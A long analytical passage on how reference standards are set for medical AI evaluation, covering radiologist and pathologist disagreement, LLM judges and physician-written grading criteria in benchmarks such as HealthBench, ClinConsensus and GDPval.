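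*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* describes a database of 1,018 chest CT scans whose readers were deliberately not required to agree. Four experienced thoracic radiologists read the scans in two phases. In the blinded phase, each radiologist worked alone and marked every lesion as a nodule of at least 3 mm, a smaller nodule, or a larger abnormality that was not a nodule. In the unblinded phase, each one reviewed their own marks alongside the other three radiologists' anonymized marks and gave a final opinion. The radiologists did not discuss the scans, and the database kept all four opinions.

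Each radiologist could correct oversights after seeing the others' marks, but they still often disagreed. Armato and his coauthors counted 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist had marked as a nodule of at least 3 mm. All four had given that label to only 928 of them (34.7%).

Anyone who uses the collection has to decide how many radiologists must mark a nodule for it to count as real. *Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* tested the effect of that decision by forming panels of two or three from a group of four radiologists and scoring the remaining radiologists against them. The number of "true" nodules ranged from 15 to 89, depending on who was on the panel and how the researchers combined their marks. The tested radiologists' average sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 83.2%. A published sensitivity for a nodule detector is therefore hard to interpret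 without knowing the rule that defined a nodule.

Keeping the separate opinions lets researchers try several rules for combining them, but researchers can also use them to avoid difficult cases. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network*, from 2026, tested a program that classifies nodules as benign or malignant. Its reference standard was the median of at least three radiologists' suspicion scores, from 1 to 5. It counted nodules with a median of 2 or less as benign and those with 4 or more as malignant, and left the rest out of its results. Radiologists found those nodules the hardest to classify, and a program would probably make the most mistakes on them. The scores are also opinions about images, with no biopsy to confirm them.

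### Evidence behind approved eye software

Regulators do not necessarily require a strong reference standard, and outsiders often can't tell what evidence a regulator saw. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) identified 36 AI products for analyzing eye images that were approved in Europe, Australia or the US. They explain that the rules cover medical devices in general, so views can differ on how much evidence a particular product needs. Only the US regulator published details of the main trials behind its approvals, and it had approved three of the 36 products.

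Seven products had no published evidence of their performance. Ong and colleagues found 131 studies of the other 29 products. In 29 of those studies, the researchers compared the software with human readers and had no other reference standard to show what the readers missed. More than 60% of the 131 studies had funding or coauthors from the manufacturer.

### Radiologists checking an LLM judge

Researchers now also use radiologist panels to check language models. For *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored all 12,000 answers as 1 (inaccurate), 2 (incomplete or ambiguous) or 3 (accurate).

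Three board-certified radiologists independently scored a random sample of 1,200 answers without seeing the judge's scores. A senior radiologist then joined them to settle the disputed cases, and all four could read the judge's scores and reasons as they did so. The judge's scores matched the final labels on 90.5% of the answers.

The judge influenced the panel labels that were meant to test it. In a subset of 65 disputed answers, the radiologists' agreement on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, rose from 0.13 to 0.85 after they read the judge's reasons. They adopted the judge's reasoning in about 90% of these cases. Shin and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge helps experts reach a consistent standard. Its comments did draw attention to some real errors, and the radiologists lowered their scores for ten answers. But the radiologists would also have become more consistent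 if they had deferred to the judge. A second panel that settled the same disputes without the judge's comments could have distinguished between the two explanations.

The effect on the headline figure was small, because the judge had already agreed with the individual radiologists on 88.8% to 89.9% of answers. The bigger problem is that nearly all the answers were good, so a judge that gave every answer the top score would have agreed with the panel about 98% of the time. The judge scored about 9% of all answers below 3, which would be roughly 110 in a sample of 1,200. It had marked down 102 answers that the panel accepted as accurate, so the panel apparently overruled most of its low scores.

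Shin and colleagues also report a "critical miss rate" of 0.17%, because the judge gave the top score to only two answers that the panel considered inaccurate. This rate is a share of all 1,200 answers, but the judge found such serious errors in only about 1% of the full set, or around a dozen per 1,200. The two misses could therefore be more than a tenth of the serious errors in the sample.

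## Reference standards for tissue slides

A biopsy result, like an X-ray or CT label, is a person's interpretation of an image, although researchers who label scans often treat it as the final answer. A pathologist examines thin slices of stained tissue and assigns them to a diagnostic category. For some categories, qualified pathologists disagree about half the time.

### 115 pathologists and 240 breast biopsies

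Elmore, Longton and Carney (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, tested 115 pathologists from eight US states, all with at least a year's experience of breast tissue. Each read 60 biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per biopsy and no time limit. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into four categories:

- benign without atypia;
- atypia, an overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells that is not cancer but raises the risk of it;
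- ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts;
- invasive cancer.

Three pathologists with international reputations in breast pathology set the reference standard. They first diagnosed every case independently, and all three agreed on 75%. They settled the rest by discussion over four full-day meetings. In one case, two of the three had missed a tiny area of invasive cancer, so a majority vote would presumably have left it out.

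The participants matched the reference standard in 75.3% of their 6,900 diagnoses.

| Reference diagnosis | Panel members before discussion, matched | Participants, matched | Participants, too severe | Participants, too mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 91% | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 80% | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 97% | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 97% | 96% | – | 4% |

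The panel members' figures are too favorable because their own opinions helped set the reference standard. Even so, one in five of their first diagnoses of the atypia cases differed from the diagnosis they later agreed on.

More experienced participants agreed with the panel slightly more often. Those who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched it 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw at least 20. Pathologists with a primary academic post matched it 81% of the time, compared with 74% for those with no academic affiliation. Participants with specialist training or a reputation as breast experts scored 79%, compared with 74% for the others, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. Only six of the 115 participants had completed a fellowship in breast pathology, too few to show much about formal specialization.

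Participants had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong. They matched the panel on 63% of the diagnoses for which they wanted a second opinion and 82% of the others. But they wanted a second opinion on only about a third of their diagnoses, which included just over half of the roughly 1,700 disagreements with the panel. A system that relied on raters to refer their own doubtful cases would have missed the remaining disagreements.

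Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. For *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight states read the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, they repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but only 53% of atypia cases. Lasting differences in knowledge or strictness can't explain the changed diagnoses, because they would lead a pathologist to the same answer both times. Many of these slides probably lie so close to a diagnostic boundary that the same person can put them on either side, so more training may do little for such cases.

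### Case mix and single slides

Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of their biopsies, compared with 4–10% in practice. "That's not reality," the pathologist Shi Wei told Titus (2015) in the trade magazine CAP Today. Weaver, a co-author of the study, wrote in a letter to the magazine, *Breast pathology study*, that the media had mistaken the results for a measure of overall accuracy, which would require correcting for how common each diagnosis is.

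Elmore and colleagues published that correction in 2016 for women in their fifties. They estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses, as The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports. In the test set, about 15% of diagnoses were too mild and 10% too severe. With a realistic mix of cases, 3.2% would be too mild and 4.6% too severe. Overly severe diagnoses become the more common error because most biopsies are benign, and a pathologist can only err on a benign slide by making the diagnosis too severe.

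The same correction makes diagnoses of atypia look worse. The panel would confirm only about 38% of them and downgrade 53.6% to benign. The original 48% is the participants' sensitivity to atypia, while the 38% is their precision, which is lower in practice than in the test set because atypia is rarer.

Critics also objected to the use of a single slide. In practice, pathologists can examine more slides, order special stains and ask a colleague. In *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, a roundtable led by Halasey, pathology professor David Dabbs said this disqualified the study as a picture of real practice. His objection is a good reason not to read 75% as the accuracy patients receive. But the panel read the same slides, so the missing material doesn't easily explain why participants disagreed with the panel.

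Dabbs's other objection is harder to answer. A pathologist who hesitates between atypia and low-grade DCIS on a needle biopsy may choose atypia deliberately, because a surgeon will remove the whole lesion anyway and the pathologist can then make the more serious diagnosis with much better evidence. Some of the diagnoses that counted as too mild may have been sensible caution. Elmore and colleagues gave participants no standard definitions and did not tell them whether to consider treatment, so we can't distinguish caution from error in their data.

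### Specialist panels for prostate cancer

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how abnormal the glands look, and the grade helps doctors decide on treatment. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer From Biopsy Specimens* (Nagpal et al., 2020) used a panel of six specialists in urologic pathology with an average of 25 years' experience. Two of them graded each biopsy independently. If they disagreed, a third reviewed it, and the majority opinion became the reference standard.

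General pathologists matched the specialists' grade on 58.0% of biopsies that contained a tumor, while Google's algorithm matched it on 71.7%. Both matched the specialists more than 94% of the time on the simpler question of whether a biopsy contained a tumor. General pathologists would therefore be adequate raters for a dataset that records whether cancer is present, but much weaker ones for a dataset that grades it.

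Specialist panels also graded the test biopsies for the PANDA challenge, a competition to build grading algorithms (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*). The training labels, by contrast, came from existing pathology reports for the Dutch biopsies and from a single specialist for the Swedish ones. On Dutch test cases, the algorithms agreed with the specialists more closely than a group of general pathologists did. On American cases, another group of general pathologists did about as well as the algorithms. The algorithms had trained on biopsies from the center that supplied the Dutch test cases, so they may have learned its grading habits, which the general pathologists had no chance to do.

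### Thirteen teams of adjudicators

Large studies sometimes divide adjudication among several teams, which shows how much a measured error rate can depend on who adjudicates. *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system is comparable to traditional microscopy* (Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pathologists diagnose as accurately from a screen as through a microscope. Sixteen pathologists each diagnosed about 500 cases both ways. Pairs of adjudicators compared every diagnosis with the one in the patient's original report, without knowing which method the pathologist had used. They called a disagreement major if it would change the patient's care, and a third adjudicator settled disputes between them.

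| Major disagreement with the original diagnosis | Screen | Microscope |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Team with the lowest rate | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Team with the highest rate | 13.1% | 21.1% |

The adjudicators' standards do not account for all of this range. Wharton and colleagues formed the teams by availability and did not assign cases to them at random, so some may have had harder cases. One team with unusually high rates handled only 2% of the adjudications.

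The comparison between screen and microscope is more reliable than either rate alone because the same team judged both of a pathologist's diagnoses for a case, so a strict team raised both rates. If different teams had judged the two methods, a difference in strictness could easily have hidden the 0.6-point gap between the methods or made it look ten times larger. The same problem would arise if one group of experts graded one chatbot and another group graded its competitor.

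Wharton and colleagues think much of the disagreement arose because the original diagnoses were too long. Hospitals had not condensed them because of staff shortages during the pandemic, while the participating pathologists typically wrote about 34 characters. Adjudicators found major disagreements in 9.6% of comparisons with a long original diagnosis and 5.5% of those with a short one. The pattern held for 12 of the 13 teams and remained after accounting for a list of difficult case types. The cases with long reports may still have been more complicated, since pathologists took slightly longer to diagnose them.

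Two Roche employees then adjudicated the diagnoses again. They compared each pathologist's two diagnoses with each other and consulted the original diagnosis only if the two had a major disagreement. The error rate for the screen fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Easier comparisons may partly explain the drop, but the method also lowered the rate because nobody checked matching diagnoses against the original, even if the pathologist had made the same mistake on the screen and through the microscope. The 3.0% is therefore not simply a more accurate estimate than the 8.0%.

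The study also shows how a correct observation can be marked wrong. In a separate test, pathologists had to identify features in marked areas of slides, and the answer key listed one feature per area. When the key listed osteoclasts, which break down bone, 24 of the 29 wrong answers were osteocytes, another kind of bone cell often found beside them. Wharton and colleagues think some of these pathologists had correctly identified a cell that was present but not in the key.

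### Dividing the work between students and pathologists

Pathologists' time is scarce, and drawing outlines around tissue is slow work. Amgad, Elfandy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured crowdsourcing enables convolutional segmentation of histology images*, therefore assigned the work by level of training. They recruited 20 medical students and graduates, three junior pathology residents and two senior pathologists to mark the types of tissue in 151 breast cancer slides. The process had four parts:

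1. A coordinator and senior pathologists identified 21 difficult slides and gave them only to the residents and senior pathologists. All participants shared the other 130.
2. Students watched training videos and received detailed feedback on their first slide. They concentrated on common tissue types and asked about unfamiliar ones in a group chat, where everyone could read the answers.
3. The senior pathologists and the coordinator reviewed all the outlines and drew corrections in a separate layer on top.
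4. All 25 people also marked ten extra areas without any feedback, so that the researchers could compare them.

Amgad and colleagues measured disagreement by how little two people's outlines overlapped, from 0 for identical outlines to 1 for no overlap. The reported values are medians.

| Tissue | Two senior pathologists | Student and senior pathologist | Before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
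| Tumor | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Stroma (supporting tissue) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Areas dense with lymphocytes (immune cells) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Necrosis (dead tissue) | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Students outlined tumors about as consistently as the senior pathologists did. The senior pathologists came close to agreeing on necrosis, but students could not mark it reliably, so that label needed expertise. On lymphocytes, the senior pathologists disagreed with each other nearly as much as they did with the students. Participants had to judge by eye whether lymphocytes filled at least 80% of an area, so a clearer definition would probably help more than better-qualified raters. However, only two senior pathologists took part, so the first column describes a single pair.

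The pathologists' review mattered most for rare tissue types. Students usually left out blood vessels, for example, and the pathologists had to add them. The pathologists made few changes to common types. They altered the lymphocyte outlines by a median of 0.08, although their own outlines differed from students' by 0.54 when everyone worked independently. Students had received help on the reviewed slides, which may explain some of the gap. The pathologists may also have accepted borderline outlines that they would have drawn differently themselves, as can happen whenever an expert edits someone else's label.

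Computer models trained on the students' outlines of the ten extra areas scored 0.820 for overlap with the corrected slides, and models trained on the senior pathologists' outlines scored 0.822. This supports using students for common tissue, although the test was small and students had first drawn many of the corrected outlines used for scoring. Because the corrections were separate, *Learning from crowds in digital pathology using scalable variational Gaussian processes* could build training sets with and without the pathologists' changes.

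### Six students per image

*NuCLS* (Amgad, Atteya and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to individual cell nuclei, collecting over 220,000 annotations with 32 non-pathologists (medical students and graduates) and seven pathologists. For most of the images, one non-pathologist labeled the nuclei and two coordinators corrected the labels. A senior pathologist reviewed galleries of the results and left short instructions such as "change all to tumor", which takes far less time than relabeling each nucleus.

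For a smaller set of images, many people labeled the same nuclei, and a statistical procedure combined their labels without anyone correcting them. The procedure starts by treating all raters as equally reliable and estimates the most likely type of each nucleus. It then estimates how reliable each rater is for each type, gives more weight to the reliable ones and repeats the process. This can outperform a majority vote when some raters are better than others, but it can't detect an error that nearly everyone makes, because it measures reliability by agreement with the group.

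The non-pathologists' combined labels had an AUC of 0.93 when every nucleus counted equally, which gave common cell types the most weight. The AUC fell to 0.75 when every type counted equally, because the non-pathologists were much worse at rare types. Adding non-pathologists improved accuracy up to about six per image and hardly at all beyond that. For broad groups of cell types, agreement (alpha) was 0.66 among pathologists and 0.60 among non-pathologists.

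Participants disagreed more about where nuclei were than about their types. In these images, 53% of the immune cells were found by at least 16 of the 18 non-pathologists, compared with only 21% of the fibroblasts, which are paler and more scattered. The reference standard included a nucleus only if at least two pathologists had marked it, so overlooking a faint nucleus that only one pathologist had noticed could not count as a miss.

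Suggestions from a computer model raised the non-pathologists' AUC from 0.92 to 0.95. Non-pathologists were also more easily influenced than pathologists, with a kappa of 0.74 between their labels with and without suggestions, compared with 0.87 for pathologists. The pathologists who set the reference standard also saw the suggestions, so some of the improvement may come from both groups following the same advice.

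Neither project tested whether medical students were necessary. *Crowdsourcing for translational research* reports that members of the public used an online tutorial to learn to recognize cancer in specially stained samples, and that their combined answers agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with one another. That task was narrower than naming every tissue or cell on a slide. Amgad and colleagues also did not record how long participants or reviewers took in either project, so they can't say how much pathologist time their method saved.

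### Evidence from outside the panel

A panel can agree on a wrong diagnosis. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that they had no evidence that their experts' diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did. To check whether a panel is right, researchers need evidence that does not depend on another reader's opinion of the same slide.

Special stains and molecular tests can provide a reference standard by showing whether cells contain a particular protein or gene. Amgad and colleagues recommend such stains for cell types that even pathologists confuse on ordinary slides. But Eric Walk, then chief medical officer of Roche Diagnostics, which sells tissue tests, told Halasey that no suitable marker existed for breast atypia. So this kind of standard may be missing in the cases where pathologists disagree most.

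Patient outcomes are closer to what doctors want to know, but they take a long time to observe and are hard to interpret. Walk cited a Mayo Clinic study that followed 698 women with atypia for an average of more than 12 years, during which about 20% developed invasive cancer. If a woman stays healthy, that doesn't prove her diagnosis was wrong, because most women with atypia stay healthy. Researchers would have to compare groups, for example to see whether cancer was more common among women the panel diagnosed with atypia than among women only the participants diagnosed with it. Treatment complicates the comparison, because a lesion can't become cancer after a surgeon has removed it.

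In 2019, Nagpal and colleagues compared an algorithm's grades of surgically removed prostates with those of general pathologists. The algorithm's grades tended to separate patients with better and worse outcomes more clearly, but the evidence was not conclusive.

The nearest equivalents for text are cited sources, executed code and checked proofs. A rater who compares a claim with its cited source can tell whether the source supports the claim, but not whether the source is right. Running a program against tests reveals failures that a reader might overlook, but only for the inputs the tests cover. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to judge the argument, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

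Medical advice rarely has such a check. A cited guideline can confirm a dose, but it may not settle whether a chatbot should have asked another question or sent someone to hospital. Developers seldom learn what happened to people who followed the advice, which would be the equivalent of a patient outcome.

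## Physicians grading chatbot answers at scale in HealthBench

Researchers usually ask doctors to judge medical advice when it can't be checked against anything but raters' opinions. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply to each of 5,000 health conversations should and shouldn't contain. An LLM judge checks new answers against those criteria, so a doctor doesn't have to read each one.

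### From criteria to a score

According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the grading criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

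Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. Stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections earns 7 points, and recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one costs 8. The score for an answer is

score = points from all criteria met, including negative ones / total positive points available.

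Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a separate implementation of the benchmark, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 |
| Tells her to consult a professional about doses | 4 |
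| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

Points for coverage can outweigh a serious error. An answer that covers all four topics and avoids both faults scores 22/22. If it covers all four but invents clinical information, it scores 14/22 (64%), which is still higher than the 12/22 (55%) for a shorter answer that covers only the first two topics and contains nothing false.

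HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that apply across many conversations, 3,671 in total. Its developers defined these in advance for critical behavior, such as sending someone with an emergency to hospital, and several physicians validated them. The judge (GPT-4.1 in the original) sees the conversation, the answer and one criterion of either kind at a time, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion.

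The criteria record expert judgment so that other people can use it later. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues collected Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, for HealthBench questions. They had GPT-4.1 score 3,474 of them against the criteria, so no physician had to read them. Their own coders had no clinical expertise. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews contained it.

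However, physicians can write specific criteria only for errors they anticipate. A general criterion such as "invents clinical information" can cover errors they didn't anticipate, but the judge then has to recognize the invention, so the result again depends on the judge's medical knowledge.

According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and OpenAI turns their feedback into new criteria. *Health-SCORE* (2026) instead condensed HealthBench's criteria into 29 general ones by grouping similar criteria and having experts revise the groups. General criteria are easier to reuse on new questions but lose the clinical details that made the originals hard to satisfy.

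### How well the judge matches physicians

To check the judge, 186 of the physicians graded answers against the consensus criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report 60,896 grades on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. The judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 cases, they got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with each other.

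The physicians' 0.681 is an average of two very different levels of agreement. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In 100 cases with two graders, both would therefore say "met" in about 66 and "not met" in about 12, and they would disagree on the other 22 or so. These counts give an F1 of 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", which average to 0.68. So when one physician said that an answer failed a criterion, the other agreed only about half the time.

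HealthBench's developers also report agreement of 55–75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the judge. These are probably macro-F1 scores for different themes, because raw agreement was higher, at about 77%. Borgohain and Mariathas report macro-F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians.

A judge that agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other is roughly as reliable as another physician, but it could be much worse than a perfect judge. Suppose each physician is right 87% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians would then agree 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), while a perfect judge would agree with each of them 87% of the time.

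Changing the judge can also change the scores a lot. Inspect Evals uses the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, after finding no significant difference between three small judges in how well they matched the physicians. On 250 conversations, it measured an error rate of 20.1% for OpenAI's o1 on the consensus criteria, compared with 8% in the original results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 0.02 originally. Sampling error is only about two points, so these gaps must come from the judge or some other difference in the implementation. Two HealthBench scores are hard to compare unless the same judge produced both.

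### What the physicians disagreed about

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the physicians' "met" and "not met" labels into three parts.

| Source | Share of variance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others on average |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything specific to an answer, a physician's reading of it, or chance |

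Physicians' small share of the variation means that consistent differences in how strictly they graded mattered little. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in knowledge could still matter, because two physicians who are equally lenient overall may miss different errors, and that variation falls in the remainder.

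Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole remainder as noise in the physicians' judgments, but their model has no term for how good each answer was. If one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, the labels vary even when every physician agrees. The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate these two sources of variance. Physicians disagreed on 22% of cases, which accounts for a variance of about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. After subtracting the physicians' differences in leniency, just under 60 of the 81.8 percentage points come from physicians disagreeing about the same answer, and the other 20 or so come from differences between answers that physicians agreed about.

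The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. Part of the data had labels, assigned in a separate group process, for whether each conversation contained uncertainty and what kind.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
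| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement (the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without) were 2.55 times higher when information was missing (28/72) than when there was no uncertainty (13.2/86.8). Physicians can presumably agree that an answer should state that the evidence is unsettled, but if they don't know the patient's age or medication, each may imagine a different patient.

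The effect is clear, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The effect may also come partly from the criteria, since conversations with missing context probably had more criteria about whether the chatbot asked for it. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases in that group of criteria, more than in any other. Researchers could test this directly by adding the missing facts to the same conversations and having physicians grade the answers again.

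Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of physicians grading in their own specialty, but this is weak evidence that specialization doesn't matter. The data didn't record physicians' specialties, so the researchers had a language model assign a specialty to each conversation and assumed that each physician belonged to the one they had graded most often. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases were in that specialty. Family and internal medicine made up 41% of the conversations, so physicians from other fields could easily have been mislabeled. Mislabeling can hide real differences, and Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that the test could have missed an effect.

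The disagreement rate was also a poor measure of expertise, because a specialist can raise it by catching an error that a generalist missed. The consensus criteria also mostly concern general behavior. A fairer test would record physicians' specialties and have them grade criteria that depend on specialist facts.

No physician graded the same case twice, as the breast pathologists did, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement is simple inconsistency.

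### Opinion, guidelines and untested criteria

Shah, who works outside OpenAI on another medical benchmark, MedHELM, called grading against physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Critics mostly object to the source of the criteria and to how little of the judging anyone has checked.

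Borgohain and Mariathas cite Mutisya and colleagues' argument that relying on expert opinion instead of clinical guidelines may increase disagreement. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, also consider hand-written criteria subjective and hard to produce in large numbers. They had an AI system generate 92 questions and 1,691 criteria from a lung cancer guideline and the evidence around it, and report 90% agreement with clinicians (kappa 0.77). Under their scoring, an answer with a catastrophic mistake fails, however good its coverage.

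Graders can't use guidelines to judge everything HealthBench measures, such as whether a chatbot explained something clearly or should have asked another question. Even within lung cancer, only seven of the 92 GAPS questions tested decisions that the evidence partially supported. A guideline-based criterion is easier to check, but someone still has to decide whether the guideline applies to the patient.

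For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the evidence behind them, and two more adjudicated disputes. They matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, for example by distinguishing "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of". Having colleagues check the evidence would catch an unsupported opinion, though it adds work for every criterion.

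The check on GPT-4.1 as a judge is incomplete because it used only the 34 consensus criteria. These made up 6,152 of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues applied, or 15%. Nobody had compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on the other 85%.

GPT-4.1 may do better on criteria written for individual conversations. It is easy to check whether an answer says that antibiotics don't treat viruses, while *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion such as "does not overstate certainty" leaves the judge to decide what counts. But some criteria for individual conversations require detailed medical knowledge, and GPT-4.1 could be worse at those. Physicians could find out by grading a random sample of them.

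### ClinConsensus: thirty criteria per case

ClinConsensus provides some of that evidence, because its check on the judges included criteria for individual cases. Zheng and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, had 141 licensed physicians build 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each. Every criterion counts equally. An answer earns credit only if it meets at least ten:

credit = (criteria met − 9) / 21, or zero if it meets nine or fewer.

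An answer that meets 20 criteria scores 52%, and one that meets nine scores zero. Zheng and colleagues chose ten as the cutoff because physicians' answers to 285 cases met an average of 10.2 criteria. But the median was nine, so at least half of those answers would have earned no credit.

HealthBench shows a similar gap, with physicians writing without AI scoring 0.13 and OpenAI's April 2025 models scoring 0.49. Physicians often write short replies, which may have lowered their score because completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they gave poor advice. In the Hannover study, evaluators almost always preferred the physicians' much shorter answers. A long list of criteria measures how many relevant points an answer covers, which is different from how useful a doctor would consider it.

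In ClinConsensus, two groups of physicians graded the same answers from 11 models to 250 cases. Most of the 90 physicians in one group were residents, while the 45 in the other were more senior. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the answers. The average was higher than HealthBench's 0.681, although raw agreement was about the same, at roughly 77%. Physicians marked about half of ClinConsensus's criteria as met, and an even split raises macro-F1 for the same raw agreement. It also means chance explains less of the agreement, so the ClinConsensus result is still somewhat stronger.

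Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and a small Qwen model trained on physicians' labels as judges. GPT-5.1 had an average macro-F1 of 0.759 against the two groups of physicians, close to the groups' agreement with each other. But it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the physicians. A judge can therefore do as well as a physician on macro-F1 and still give scores about 15 points too low.

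The trained Qwen judge did better, scoring 0.826. The test used answers from models the judge hadn't seen in training, but the cases were apparently the same 250, so it may have learned how physicians interpret the criteria for those cases. Its advantage could be smaller on new cases.

ClinConsensus also suggests that a benchmark with only general criteria would overstate how well models handle the clinical content of a case. Models met 60.2% of general criteria, such as those about communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about clinical content. The specific criteria are expensive, however. Each case took 8–16 physician-hours to write and another 2–4 to check. Zheng and colleagues put the total cost at roughly 1.6 million yuan, or 640 yuan per case. That is only about 40 yuan an hour, so the hours or the cost may be inaccurate.

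### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor to HealthBench for clinicians' own questions. OpenMFM's summary of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), reports that 190 physicians contributed and that the final 525 tasks were chosen from 15,079 candidates. One physician wrote each conversation and its criteria, another reviewed them, and a final adjudication settled ambiguities. This process should remove some unclear or idiosyncratic criteria, although physicians can agree on a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

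The scoring now penalizes length. An answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. When OpenAI set GPT-5.4 to write longer answers, the answers grew by about 1,300 characters and gained 3.9 points before the penalty. The penalty for that many extra characters is 3.8 points, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

Physicians in the relevant specialty also answered the tasks, without AI help. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 outperforms them even though they had unlimited time and web access. The version in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 51.0 on consultations, compared with 42.7 for the physicians, and 64.1 on writing and documentation, compared with 32.1.

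GPT-5.4 was also the judge, and models often favor their own answers. However, physicians rated task difficulty against OpenAI's models, and the final set includes extra difficult tasks, so it may be harder for those models than for others. If physicians graded a sample of both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them, their grades would show whether the judge favored GPT-5.4.

### GDPval: experts comparing finished work

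Experts in other professions also disagree about which piece of work is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as accounting, law and nursing. Professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) created the tasks from their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and its reference files and ranked two or more unlabeled results, one of which came from a human professional.

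Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok, so experts could sometimes guess the source, as the Hannover evaluators nearly always did.

For each comparison, a grader's verdict counted as 1 if the model's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's was better. Then

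agreement = 1 − the difference between the two verdicts,

averaged over all comparisons. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time by this measure, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because two graders who tossed a coin would reach 50%. So would a grader who called everything a tie, even if the experts never did.

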